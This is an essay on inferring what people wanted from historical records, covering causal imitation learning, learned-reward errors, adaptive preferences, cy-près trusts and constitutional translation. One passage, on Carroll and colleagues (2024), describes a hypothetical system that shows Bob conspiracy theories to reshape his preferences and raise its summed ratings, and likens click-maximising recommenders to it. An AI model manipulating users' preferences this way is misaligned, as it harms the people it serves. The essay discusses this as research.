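The hidden temperature is an unobserved confounder, meaning something missing from the data that affected both what people did and how well it turned out. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which drones film cars on a motorway. The films show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also respond to. In a simplified version with only yes-or-no variables, the driver always does the right thing and gets a reward of 1. A learner that copies the driver perfectly, given what the drone can see, gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

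Zhang and colleagues prove when such copying can succeed. They remove the arrows that lead out of the action in the causal graph, then look for a set of inputs, all visible to the learner, that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward. If such a set exists, a learner that copies how the demonstrator acted given those inputs will earn the same reward. If not, no method can be guaranteed to succeed from the graph alone. The motorway example fails this test because the tail light affects both what the driver does and whether that action is right. If drivers responded to the light but it made no difference to the result, copying would work. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to sequences of actions.

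*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies this to longer tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass helps predict the demonstrator's turns while the wind stays the same, but relying on it after the wind changes sends the robot into walls. In a medium-sized maze, the demonstrator succeeded in 87.6% of attempts. Four ordinary methods never succeeded, while the two new methods, which leave out the compass based on the causal graph, succeeded in 90.7% and 84.3%.

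The hardest maze, which used a humanoid robot, is less informative because the demonstrator succeeded in only 7% of attempts and ordinary cloning in 5%. More important for old records, the ordinary methods did about as well as the new ones until the wind changed, so no test under the old conditions would have revealed their weakness. The new methods also need researchers to supply the causal graph. For an old kitchen, they would have to know that the larder's temperature mattered even though nobody recorded it.

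A hidden circumstance may also have become more or less common since the records were made. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, show that the effect of such a change depends on whether the circumstance affected what people wanted or only what their actions led to. Suppose a household served fresh meat at 70% of its dinners and salted meat at the other 30%, depending on whether it had guests. The guests got the fresh meat if they came to 70% of the dinners, and the salted meat if they came to 30%. A learner that doesn't know how often guests came can't tell which meat was for guests, and may serve everyone the wrong one. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that in such cases the records can be useless for imitation.

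If the hidden circumstance affected only the dynamics, as the larder's temperature did, any policy that reproduces the recorded states and actions is provably optimal. This result requires that the learner can now observe the circumstance and that everything it now encounters occurred in the old data. The old data includes cold larders but no refrigerators, so the result doesn't apply to a learner that encounters a refrigerator.

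### The same mistake in learned rewards

Inferring wishes instead of copying acts doesn't remove the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn a reward function from judgements about which of two courses of events is better. The programs applied the same exponential choice rule as before to each pair. A computer made the comparisons using a known reward function, so the researchers knew the true wishes. Each program had more than 52,000 comparisons.

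| Simulated robot's task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the patient's face, where moving it further in one direction brings it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot pushed the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The learned reward scored this policy 277, compared with 124 for one that fed the patient properly, so the failure came from the reward rather than from poor planning.

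Results were worse when the reward's inputs included information unrelated to what people wanted. In the reaching task, removing the angles and speeds of the robot's joints from these inputs greatly improved the results. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reliably reveal this problem, since across the experiments it sometimes rose while the robot's performance fell.

Old records could mislead a learner in a similar way. Suppose farm labourers never had enough to eat and always chose the fattier of two cuts of meat. "The more fat the better" and "enough fat, but not too much" would predict their choices equally well. A learner that adopted the first and then planned meals for a household with plenty of food would keep adding fat past the point where the labourers would have stopped.

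### Asking people what mattered

Several recent methods get people to show which parts of a scene they were responding to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari video games and driving in a simulator. During training, the network was penalised when its attention differed from the person's gaze. In versions of the games that displayed the previous action on the screen, the average score was 27.1% higher than with ordinary cloning, compared with a 17.9% gain for the best rival method used on its own. In the driving simulator, the gains were 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% in new conditions.

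The method is based on the assumption that people look only at what matters to their decision, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts get distracted too. They also say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

In the method by Dai and colleagues, people attach small markers to the important objects and say aloud what they are doing. The program blacks out everything else in the images while it learns, and afterwards works without the markers. Ten people each spent five minutes teaching a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine with the method and five without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and about 11 without. Robots trained on seven minutes of the pooled demonstrations succeeded in more than 77% of tests when the demonstrations used the method, and about 40% when they did not.

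Designers can sometimes tell what doesn't matter without asking anybody, as when they know that a robot's task doesn't depend on the lighting. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) deals with robots that act on images and verbal instructions, and that may rely on the lighting or the camera angle. Its training method reduced the loss of performance when these changed. It is much harder to tell which circumstances made no difference to a cook in 1850.

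There are no records of eye movements from 1850, but some people wrote down their reasons. An entry such as "salted the pig today, the weather being mild" would help a learner in roughly the same way that the spoken explanations help the robot. A historian could also mark the relevant entries in an account book, though the marks would reflect the historian's opinion of what mattered to the family. Either the written reasons or the historian's marks could stop a learner from relying on the purchase of salt.

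### The cause of an act and the wish behind it

All of these remedies aim for a policy that responds to the real causes of the demonstrator's actions. That isn't enough for old records, because the old constraints and beliefs were among those causes. George Washington asked to be bled because he had a fever. A program that learned to respond only to the fever, and to ignore the weather, the furniture and the date, would have a correct causal model of his behaviour, but it would bleed every patient with a fever.

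A causal model predicts what people would have done if some input had been different. If villagers took the road to market because the landowner had closed the park, a good model predicts that they would otherwise have used the park, provided that some records come from days when it was open. The model doesn't show that they wanted a short journey, which a learner would need to know if a bus service started. To infer what the villagers wanted, the learner needs assumptions like those in IRL about what people believed and how well they planned.

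Researchers also can't get rid of a constraint by hiding it from the learner, as they would hide a brake light. A learner without information on whether the park was open would mix up open and closed days, just as the cloner mixed up cold winters and ordinary ones. It needs information about the constraint to interpret the old behaviour, even if it drops the constraint when it plans.

When people act out of habit, a learner that predicts their behaviour better may be worse at inferring what they want. If a family salts its pork mainly because it did so last year, then last year's salting is a real cause of this year's, so a learner that ignores it will predict the family's behaviour less well. But that learner may infer more accurately what the family would like to eat.

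## What if the circumstances shaped the wishes themselves?

So far the old larder has been an obstacle between the family and what it wanted, but it may also have changed what the family wanted. People with refrigerators don't need to salt pork to preserve it, yet they still buy bacon, and most would say they like it.

### Three explanations of bacon

People may always have enjoyed salted pork, and would have salted some pork even if fresh meat had kept. Or they may have come to enjoy it because there was no other meat in February. Or they may not like it much, and buy it because their parents did or every shop sells it.

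Someone planning breakfast today mainly needs to know whether people enjoy bacon, but someone reading an account book from 1850 also needs to know when they began to enjoy it. A family that bought salted pork may have wanted it from the start, or may have come to like it only after eating it for a while.

| Evidence | Always liked it | Came to like it | Habit or supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old households that could keep meat fresh | Cured some anyway | Cured little | Cured little |
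| People raised on bacon, when fresh pork is just as easy to get | Choose bacon | Choose bacon | Often switch |
| People raised without bacon, at first taste | Many like it | Few like it | Few prefer it |

Comparing grandparents with grandchildren won't settle the matter. A grandchild who has always had a refrigerator may have eaten bacon every Sunday and acquired the taste without ever needing to preserve meat. A better comparison would be between people who grew up eating bacon and people who didn't. All the explanations can also be partly true, even within one household.

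The account book is almost no help. Suppose a family prefers fresh pork at first and comes to prefer salted pork after many winters. In the old kitchen, the family would salt nearly every pig throughout, so the record would hardly change.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster calls preferences that people form this way adaptive preferences. In his account, wanting something out of reach is painful, and people relieve the pain by thinking less of it, without deciding to or noticing that they do.

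Elster contrasts unconscious adaptation with character planning, in which people recognise their frustration and deliberately cultivate wishes they can satisfy, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thinks that unconscious adaptation tends to lower people's opinion of what they can't have, and often goes too far, while character planning tends to raise their opinion of what they have. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him. But Elster says that in general we can tell the two processes apart only by looking at how the wish arose.

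A family that ate salted pork all winter could have grown fond of bacon without ever pining for fresh meat. That taste would still be an adaptive preference in the broader sense, because it came from having restricted options, but it wouldn't be sour grapes.

One of several signs Elster gives that a preference is adaptive is that it reverses when the circumstances do. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he returns to the country and soon prefers that, he had probably just got used to the city, but if he still prefers the city, he probably learned something about it. Elster warns that this sign isn't conclusive, because addictions can be irreversible too.

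He also tentatively proposes a condition for a preference to be autonomous, meaning roughly that it is the person's own. Let $P_1$ be a person's ranking when one set of options is available and $P_2$ their ranking when another is. There should then be no pair $x$ and $y$ for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x.$$

Losing the grapes may leave the fox indifferent between raspberries and strawberries, but it shouldn't reverse his preference between them. The family that once preferred fresh pork and now prefers salted fails this condition. A family that had found a good recipe for salt pork would fail it too, so a historian would need to rule out learning first.

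Elster argues that a wish can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to act on it, free not to, and knows this. People who buy bacon today pass this test, but so does a family that bought a refrigerator yesterday after thirty winters of eating salt pork. We would need to know whether people were free when they formed the taste, and a shopping receipt doesn't record that.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster never clearly distinguishes adaptation from character planning. Both have causes, and being unconscious can't be what makes adaptation bad, since people don't consciously decide to feel hungry or sleepy. Colburn argues that adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two by their results,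 arguing that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences while sour grapes does not.

A historian could learn something from whether a person's preferences fit together. Suppose a diarist dismisses fresh pork as bland but praises fresh beef, veal and fish. The odd opinion of pork might be a reaction to not having any. Covert influence is harder to find in a diary, because a writer can't record a cause they don't know about.

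### When people accept too little

In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes someone who is poor, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen denies that such a person is doing well just because they are satisfied. He also points out that desiring a thing is different from valuing it, and that people can value something they have learned to be happy without. A learner that infers wishes from what people pursue could therefore miss something they valued but had given up hope of getting.

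In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives examples from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were and would remain. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and they told Nussbaum that the biggest change was that they were cleaner.

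The programme may have changed their beliefs and options rather than their wishes. They may always have wanted to be healthy without knowing that the water was making them ill, or that the government might do something about it. Jayamma's silence is even weaker evidence of an adapted wish. If protesting could only have got her fired, even a woman who badly wanted equal pay would have kept quiet.

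According to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Serene Khader warns against three such misreadings: treating an external constraint as a fact about someone's psychology, overlooking a trade-off the person is making, and failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Khader also thinks Elster's definition doesn't fit every case. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in good ones.

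By Khader's definition, the family's liking for bacon is not an adaptive preference, however they came by it, because people can flourish and eat bacon. A daughter's lack of interest in learning to read might be one. The definition excludes harmless tastes, but anyone applying it needs a view of what flourishing is, which they can't get from any record of behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how common such preferences are. The LibreTexts chapter cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. Adapted preferences could explain this, but poorer pupils may also have had better reasons to start earning. David Clark reviewed evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt in this way.

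### Should an adapted wish count for less?

The case for discounting these preferences has four steps:

1. The person has the wish because circumstances closed off better options.
2. If those options had been open, the person would not have formed it.
3. A wish with that history is weak evidence of what is good for the person, or of what they value.
4. Anyone who decides on the person's behalf should therefore give it less weight.

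The first two steps are claims about history, which someone could in principle check by looking at similar people who had more options. The third is the most doubtful, because circumstances limit everyone. People mostly love the food they grew up with, and would have loved something else if they had grown up elsewhere. Someone who fails to become a concert pianist may come to love teaching the piano, and nobody would tell them to disregard that love because it began with a disappointment.

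Some philosophers therefore defend most adapted preferences as perfectly rational, and would let the person decide, on reflection, which ones to keep. This seems right for bacon and for the piano teacher. It is less reliable when the same upbringing shaped both the wish and the person's opinion of it. Colburn describes Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she were more obedient. By that standard, she should try to get rid of her reluctance, even though it may be the only wish here that didn't come from her upbringing.

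Critics of the fourth step call it paternalism. They ask, in Nussbaum's words, who feminists are to tell "real women what is good for them". She replies that habit and intimidation can weaken even the wish for basic liberties, so a government that never questions existing preferences may serve democracy badly. She also wants governments to guarantee people certain opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. And she gives weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and wouldn't have gone back.

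Her distinction between providing an opportunity and imposing its use answers much of the objection. Giving the family a refrigerator and some fresh pork doesn't stop it from making bacon. But a program that does the family's shopping has to choose what to buy, and if it buys fresh pork because it has discounted the family's taste for salted, it has overruled the family. The charge of paternalism is weaker when a learner is only interpreting old records. Concluding that a family in 1850 liked salted pork only because it had nothing else doesn't deprive that family of anything. The conclusion becomes paternalistic when someone uses it to correct the family's descendants.

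### What would they choose without the constraint?

One way to avoid these arguments is to ask what people would choose if the constraint were removed. This test works well for a family with steady tastes, because once it has a refrigerator, it will keep preserving food with salt only if it likes the taste.

If tastes can change, the answer may depend on when the constraint ends. Suppose a family always takes the better option and starts with values of 6 for salted pork and 10 for fresh (all numbers here are invented). Each winter, the value of the kind it eats rises by 0.2 and the value of the other falls by 0.2, with both staying between 6 and 10. In the old kitchen, the family salts its pork every year.

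| Refrigerator arrives after | Value of salted pork | Value of unsalted pork, with 5% spoiling | What the family does from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 winters | 7.6 | 7.98 | Eats fresh pork, and likes it more each year |
| 10 winters | 8.0 | 7.6 | Salts its pork, and likes it more each year |

Two families had the same original wishes and behaved the same way in the old kitchen, but they now differ permanently because one bought its refrigerator two years earlier. The test correctly shows what each would choose. But a historian relying on it would conclude that one family had always liked salt, when the constraint had produced that taste and the taste remained after the constraint was gone.

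Removing a constraint can also create new wishes. Elster cites a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. Better chances may have given soldiers exaggerated hopes. Elster suggests another explanation, that soldiers with poor chances had stopped wanting promotion, and those with better chances began to want it again. Both explanations predict the same complaints, but the contentment of soldiers with poor chances was partly a product of those chances only if the second is right.

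People's preferences can change after a constraint is lifted. A labourer who prefers the country may come to prefer the city after living in the city for five years, and then it is unclear which of his answers the test should count. Elster also describes people who want whatever they don't have, preferring London when they live in Paris and Paris when they live in London. If they became able to move and did so, they would then prefer the city they had left.

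One could give more weight to people who have tried both options. Elster considers letting everyone experiment with different ways of life before committing to one. He notes that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose between town and country with more knowledge, but would have "less substance as persons". For pork this drawback is small, and a family could eat both kinds for a few winters, but someone who died in 1870 can no longer make the comparison.

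### What if tastes never change?

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes do not change, or at least that it never helps to say they do. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They tell economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, broadly understood, and never by changes in taste.

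To make this work, they say that households don't want goods for their own sake. Households use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, such as the enjoyment of music. Write $M_j$ for how much enjoyment a person gets from music at age $j$, $t_j$ for the time they spend on it, and $K_j$ for their skill in appreciating it. Then

$$M_j = f(t_j, K_j), \qquad K_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j),$$

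where $E_j$ covers education. Each concert adds to the listener's skill, so that an hour of music later produces more enjoyment. People who have heard a lot of music listen to more of it because enjoyment has become cheaper for them, with no change in how much they want it. For heroin the sign is reversed, because past use makes each dose produce less euphoria, and users who still want a good deal of euphoria need more heroin to get it.

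In Stigler and Becker's account, the family learned over thirty winters of salt pork to make good meals from it. The account also explains why older people often change least when circumstances change permanently. Their skills suit the old conditions, and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. Younger people may switch sooner even if they want exactly the same things.

They explain habit in a similar way. Looking for a better option costs something, so people look only now and then. If a search costs $C$, the item costs $p$, and the results of a search get worse at a rate $\delta$ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

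$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}.$$

If a search costs twice as much as the item and its results get 1% worse with each purchase, a sensible shopper searches only once every 20 purchases. A family could therefore sensibly keep buying salted pork for a while after something better became available, without preferring it. But this can hardly explain why people still buy bacon, because households have had many chances to search since refrigerators became common.

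Stigler and Becker would probably reply that bacon must still have some practical advantage. It cooks quickly and keeps longer in a refrigerator than fresh pork, so the old constraint may have weakened without disappearing. Their suggestion is useful because a learner that attributed every surviving custom to acquired taste would never look for such reasons.

The theory is weaker at explaining differences between people. Two sisters may grow up eating the same breakfasts, yet only one may like bacon. Stigler and Becker admit they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. They also say their thesis can't be directly proved, and ask economists to judge it by how useful it is. When nobody has measured the skill, it is hard to distinguish "the family learned to enjoy salted pork" from "the family came to like it", because both predict that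 people with more experience of salted pork will choose it more often.

The two descriptions suggest different attitudes to the result. If tastes never change, there are no adapted tastes to discount. Stigler and Becker argue that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented the use. But a family that never had fresh pork in winter also never learned to make the most of it, so even on their theory its present choice partly reflects which foods it had practice with.

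### Rewards that depend on the setting

A change of taste also undermines the comparison of settings. If a family's taste changes between two winters, a learner that assumes steady tastes can find values that fit both records but were never the family's. Giving each setting its own reward function avoids this error but loses the advantage of a second setting. With $n$ states, one setting leaves $n$ numbers undetermined. A second setting with its own rewards adds as many unknown rewards as equations and leaves another $n$ numbers undetermined.

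The learner therefore needs a rule for how tastes change. It could follow Stigler and Becker by making past experience part of the state, so that one fixed reward function covers both "pork for a family new to salt" and "pork for a family used to it". With good enough records of what each family had eaten before, the methods for comparing settings could work again. The learner would then know how the family's wishes developed, but it still wouldn't know which of them to serve.

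Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study that choice. They extend the Markov decision process with a set $\Theta$ of states that the person's mind can be in, covering preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the dynamics describe changes in the mind as well as in the world:

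$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

An action can change what a person wants. In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before he has seen any, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his earlier state of mind. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist Bob would want it always to show them.

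Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. Showing him conspiracy theories lowers the total by 100 at the first step and raises it by 100 at every later one, so the net effect is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this. Scoring everything by Bob's initial wishes protects him from this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, the system will keep him one.

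They compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count. Each can either encourage influence that seems wrong or make the system too cautious to be useful. One resembles the removal test, because it uses the wishes the person would have had if the system had done nothing. It can still lead to bad influence, and it rules out helping people improve on what they would have become anyway. Another allows only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, this means doing nothing. A program cooking for the bacon family would have the same problem, because the family of the first winter would want it to stop salting and today's family would not.

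Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. For example, the action might at first bore or frighten someone who later values it, as education sometimes does, and the change could then be judged the opposite way. So even a learner that inferred exactly how and why a family's tastes had changed would need a further standard to choose between the old taste and the new one.

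In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it is a mistake to look for the right preferences at all. A reward function, they object, treats a person's preferences as unchanging, complete, and independent of context and other people, whereas people work out their preferences from reasons and values. When someone's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to match them. They propose that the system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in setting those standards.

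The proposal works fairly well in the kitchen. A good cook who took over from one who had always served salt pork would make the usual bacon, offer some fresh pork beside it, and see what the family left uneaten, without needing a theory of their true tastes. The proposal helps less in finding out what people wanted in 1850, because those people can't taste the fresh pork or help to set the standards. People now would also still have to agree on how far a good assistant should go along with a wish like Jayamma's apparent acceptance of low pay.

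## What did people want from options they never had?

Suppose the family's tastes never changed and a learner knows them exactly: 10 for fresh pork, 6 for salted and 0 for spoiled. A shop then starts selling bacon made from soya beans. The learner doesn't know how much the family would value it and can't infer this from the old records, because the family never had to choose between pork and something that only tastes like it.

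The learner's best choice depends on how it describes the purpose of the old behaviour. If the family wanted to salt its meat, soya bacon is no use. If it wanted food that keeps, soya bacon may do as well as ham. If it wanted to eat well, the answer depends on things the account book may not record, such as whether the family would have counted a meal without a joint of meat as Sunday dinner. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in the old kitchen, so even a learner that knew how the family ranked every old option couldn't tell which description was right.

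Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, because people leave money for purposes that later disappear.

### Money left to end slavery

Francis Jackson, a Boston opponent of slavery, died in 1861. According to *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), the case about his will, he left $10,000 to a board of trustees that included the campaigners William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips. They were to spend it on books, newspapers, lectures and other ways of creating a public sentiment that would "put an end to negro slavery in this country". He left them another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. His executor asked the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court whether the gifts were valid, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while the judges were considering the case.

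Some of Jackson's heirs claimed the money. Their lawyers argued that his object was "not to educate, feed, clothe or transport slaves; but to free them", and the slaves were now free.

The court instead applied a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". It covers charitable gifts that were lawful and workable when the donor died but later became impracticable or illegal. If the donor had a general charitable purpose and didn't restrict the gift to one institution or method, the court finds the nearest use it can. But if the trustees can still follow the donor's instructions, they must, even if a better use has since emerged. In the kitchen example, this rule could require the family to keep salting pork indefinitely, because having a refrigerator doesn't make salting impracticable.

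How far a court can redirect the money depends heavily on the donor's words. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 to redeem poor slaves, and in 1723 Thomas Betton left half the income of his estate to redeem British slaves in Turkey or Barbary, the coast of North Africa. By the 1830s neither fund could find enough slaves to redeem. Mico's money went to schools for newly freed people in the British colonies. Betton's went to charity schools in England and Wales, because he had mentioned Turkey and Barbary and the judges thought the colonies were too far from his intention. Yet he may have named those places only because he knew of British captives there. The judges treated the location as part of his wish, but a learner might attribute it to his circumstances.

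In Jackson's case the court identified an immediate purpose, the moral education of the public, and an ultimate one, bettering the condition of Black Americans. Abolition had not fully achieved either. The will partly supports this reading. Jackson hoped the trustees would become a permanent organisation, and he set no end date for their work, but he wanted the trustees of a separate gift for women's rights to continue until women had equal rights.

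A court official called a master then had to choose a new use for the larger fund. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to give part of it to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper, and the rest to an organisation that ran schools for freed people in the South. The other three wanted it all to go to the schools, and the master agreed with them. He reported that the paper sold no more than 3,000 copies and that slavery had ended without its help. He thought educating the freed slaves was closest to the original aim of emancipating them. The court accepted this plan. The remaining $1,049.90 of the fugitives' fund went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

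The trustees kept disagreeing. Edmund Jackson, a trustee and the donor's brother, wrote in a letter that he had backed a payment of $4,200 to the newspaper as a compromise between the factions, and that he didn't think the court had any right to decide the matter. By the time the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), he and three other trustees wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black Americans the vote. They believed Francis Jackson would have preferred this if he were alive. The court rejected their plan and removed all four as trustees.

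| One way to state Jackson's purpose | Use of the money after abolition | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Free the slaves | Goes to the heirs | The heirs |
| Spread anti-slavery opinion | A newspaper, at least in part | Four trustees, before the 1867 decree |
| Better the lives of the people in slavery | Schools | Three trustees, the master and the court |
| Make Black Americans equal citizens | A campaign for the vote | Four trustees, by 1869 |

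Before abolition, a trustee could have held any of these views and spent the money the same way. Nobody doubted that Jackson hated slavery, and the people arguing about his wishes included his brother and his political allies.

There was also good evidence for the last row. In his will, Jackson complained that Massachusetts had betrayed its own declaration that all men are born free and equal, and his gift for women's rights was meant to secure laws giving women the vote. He was plainly willing to pay for political change. But the court had ruled that a gift to change the law isn't a charity, which made the women's rights gift invalid, and in 1869 it rejected the suffrage plan on the same ground. That rejection was based on the law of charities, so it is no evidence of what Jackson wanted.

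### Translating an old instruction

Judges face a similar problem when they apply an old constitution. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues in *Fidelity in Translation* (1993) that keeping the meaning of a text can require applying it differently. In one of his first examples in the abridged version, published in *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (American Constitution Society, 2009), a pianist stays faithful to Beethoven by retuning the piano on a cold night. In another, a diplomat with orders to be polite belches after dinner in a country where this shows approval. If she does the same at the British monarch's table, she disobeys her orders.

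Lessig contrasts two kinds of interpreter. Both begin by working out what the text meant in its original setting. A one-step interpreter then applies it today exactly as people would have applied it originally. A two-step interpreter also asks which facts the writers relied on, meaning facts that would have led them to write something else if they had been different. Lessig calls these facts presuppositions. When one has changed, the interpreter looks for an application that does today what the original application did in its own setting.

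One of Lessig's examples is the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by officials. In 1791 an officer who searched a house without a warrant risked having to pay damages for trespass, so officers had a strong reason to get one. By the middle of the twentieth century, Lessig suggests, suing could cost victims more than they could recover. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) the Supreme Court therefore required state courts to exclude evidence from illegal searches. Nobody in 1791 would have found that rule in the amendment, but Lessig considers it faithful because it restores the pressure on officers that the amendment's drafters took for granted.

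His account also implies that the new rule should lapse if the old protection returns. A state that gave victims a cheap and effective way to claim compensation could fairly ask for an exemption. A learner could use the same test, so that if it has translated "salt the pork" into "put the pork in the refrigerator", it should start salting again when the power fails for a month.

Critics reply that an interpreter who decides what to preserve can also decide the result. The Fifth Amendment says that nobody may be compelled to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. When it was written, judges and magistrates did the questioning, and there were no modern police forces. Lessig argues that the protection should now cover police questioning, and so defends the warnings that American police have to give suspects. His argument works if the purpose was to protect people when officials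 question them about a crime. If the purpose was to protect them only in court, the amendment would not cover questioning at a police station. If it was to protect people from pressure by anyone powerful, the amendment might also cover an employer who questions staff about a theft.

In *Translating the Constitution*, a review of Lessig's later book on the subject, Balkin (2020) says that Lessig also uses translation to explain the Supreme Court's resistance to the New Deal and its much later decisions limiting federal power. Supporters of the method could take this as a sign that it doesn't favour either political side, but it could also mean that the method is loose enough to fit almost any decision.

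Lessig limits translators to the smallest change that keeps the meaning, and says they shouldn't try to improve the original. According to Harvard Law School's *Fidelity & Constraint*, he adds in the later book that judges have also tried to stay faithful to their role, and have abandoned translations that no longer fitted it.

But the smallest change isn't always obvious. Jackson had asked for newspapers, so the *Anti-Slavery Standard* was closest to the means he had chosen, but the schools were closer to the people he had wanted to help. To say which change was smaller, someone first had to decide whether he cared more about the means or the people.

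### What the contraceptive pill changed

Cy-près and translation both assume that a purpose stays the same and only its application changes. But a new option can also change what people care about. *Exploring techno-moral change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) develops a method for imagining such changes in advance, using the arguments people typically make about new technologies. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) explains the difficulty. People need established values to judge whether a technology is desirable, but the technology may unsettle those values.

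In *Understanding value change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022) distinguishes several ways a society's values can change. People may understand an old value differently, give it more or less importance, or adopt a new one. His main example is the contraceptive pill's effect on sexual morality, which could involve all three.

A married couple in 1890 might have six children and sleep apart to avoid having a seventh. They want to protect the wife's health and feed the children they already have. With the pill, they could have done both and still shared a bed. They would have been applying the same values to a new option. If an IRL system had correctly inferred what the couple wanted, it could account for the pill by lowering the chance of pregnancy in its dynamics.

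A change in how people rank their values is harder to detect. People in 1890 publicly prized chastity, and after the pill many gave more weight to sexual freedom and pleasure. But people had valued chastity partly because it avoided the risk of an unwanted child. If the pill removed only that reason, people may have become less chaste without caring any less about chastity for its own sake. Some philosophers suggest that the pill also made people more tolerant of homosexuality. If so, something besides the risk of pregnancy must have changed, because the pill made no difference to the consequences of sex between two women.

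The pill may also have helped to create a new value, reproductive autonomy, the idea that each woman is entitled to decide whether and when to have children. The wife in 1890 may have dreaded another pregnancy without ever thinking she had a right to avoid it. If so, the question of how highly she ranked reproductive autonomy against, say, obedience to her church may have no answer, however well a learner knows her other wishes. But the value wasn't wholly new, since people had tried to control their fertility for centuries, and it is hard to say when a practical wish became a principle.

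Some apparent changes in values may only reveal what people already thought. Van de Poel describes research by Cristina Bicchieri on norms that people follow because each wrongly believes that everyone else approves of the norm. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, for example, female genital cutting is widespread although surveys show low support for it. If many people in 1950 privately disliked the rules about sex before marriage, the pill may have let them act on a wish they already had. Before the pill arrived, a learner that inferred these people's values from their public conduct would have been wrong.

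The timing of a change might help tell these possibilities apart. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people form most of their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. If he is right, a sudden change in the behaviour of forty-year-olds is more likely to come from new options than from new values. But van de Poel also cites studies in which adults' values shifted after migration, a financial crisis or a terrorist attack, so we can't identify the cause from speed alone.

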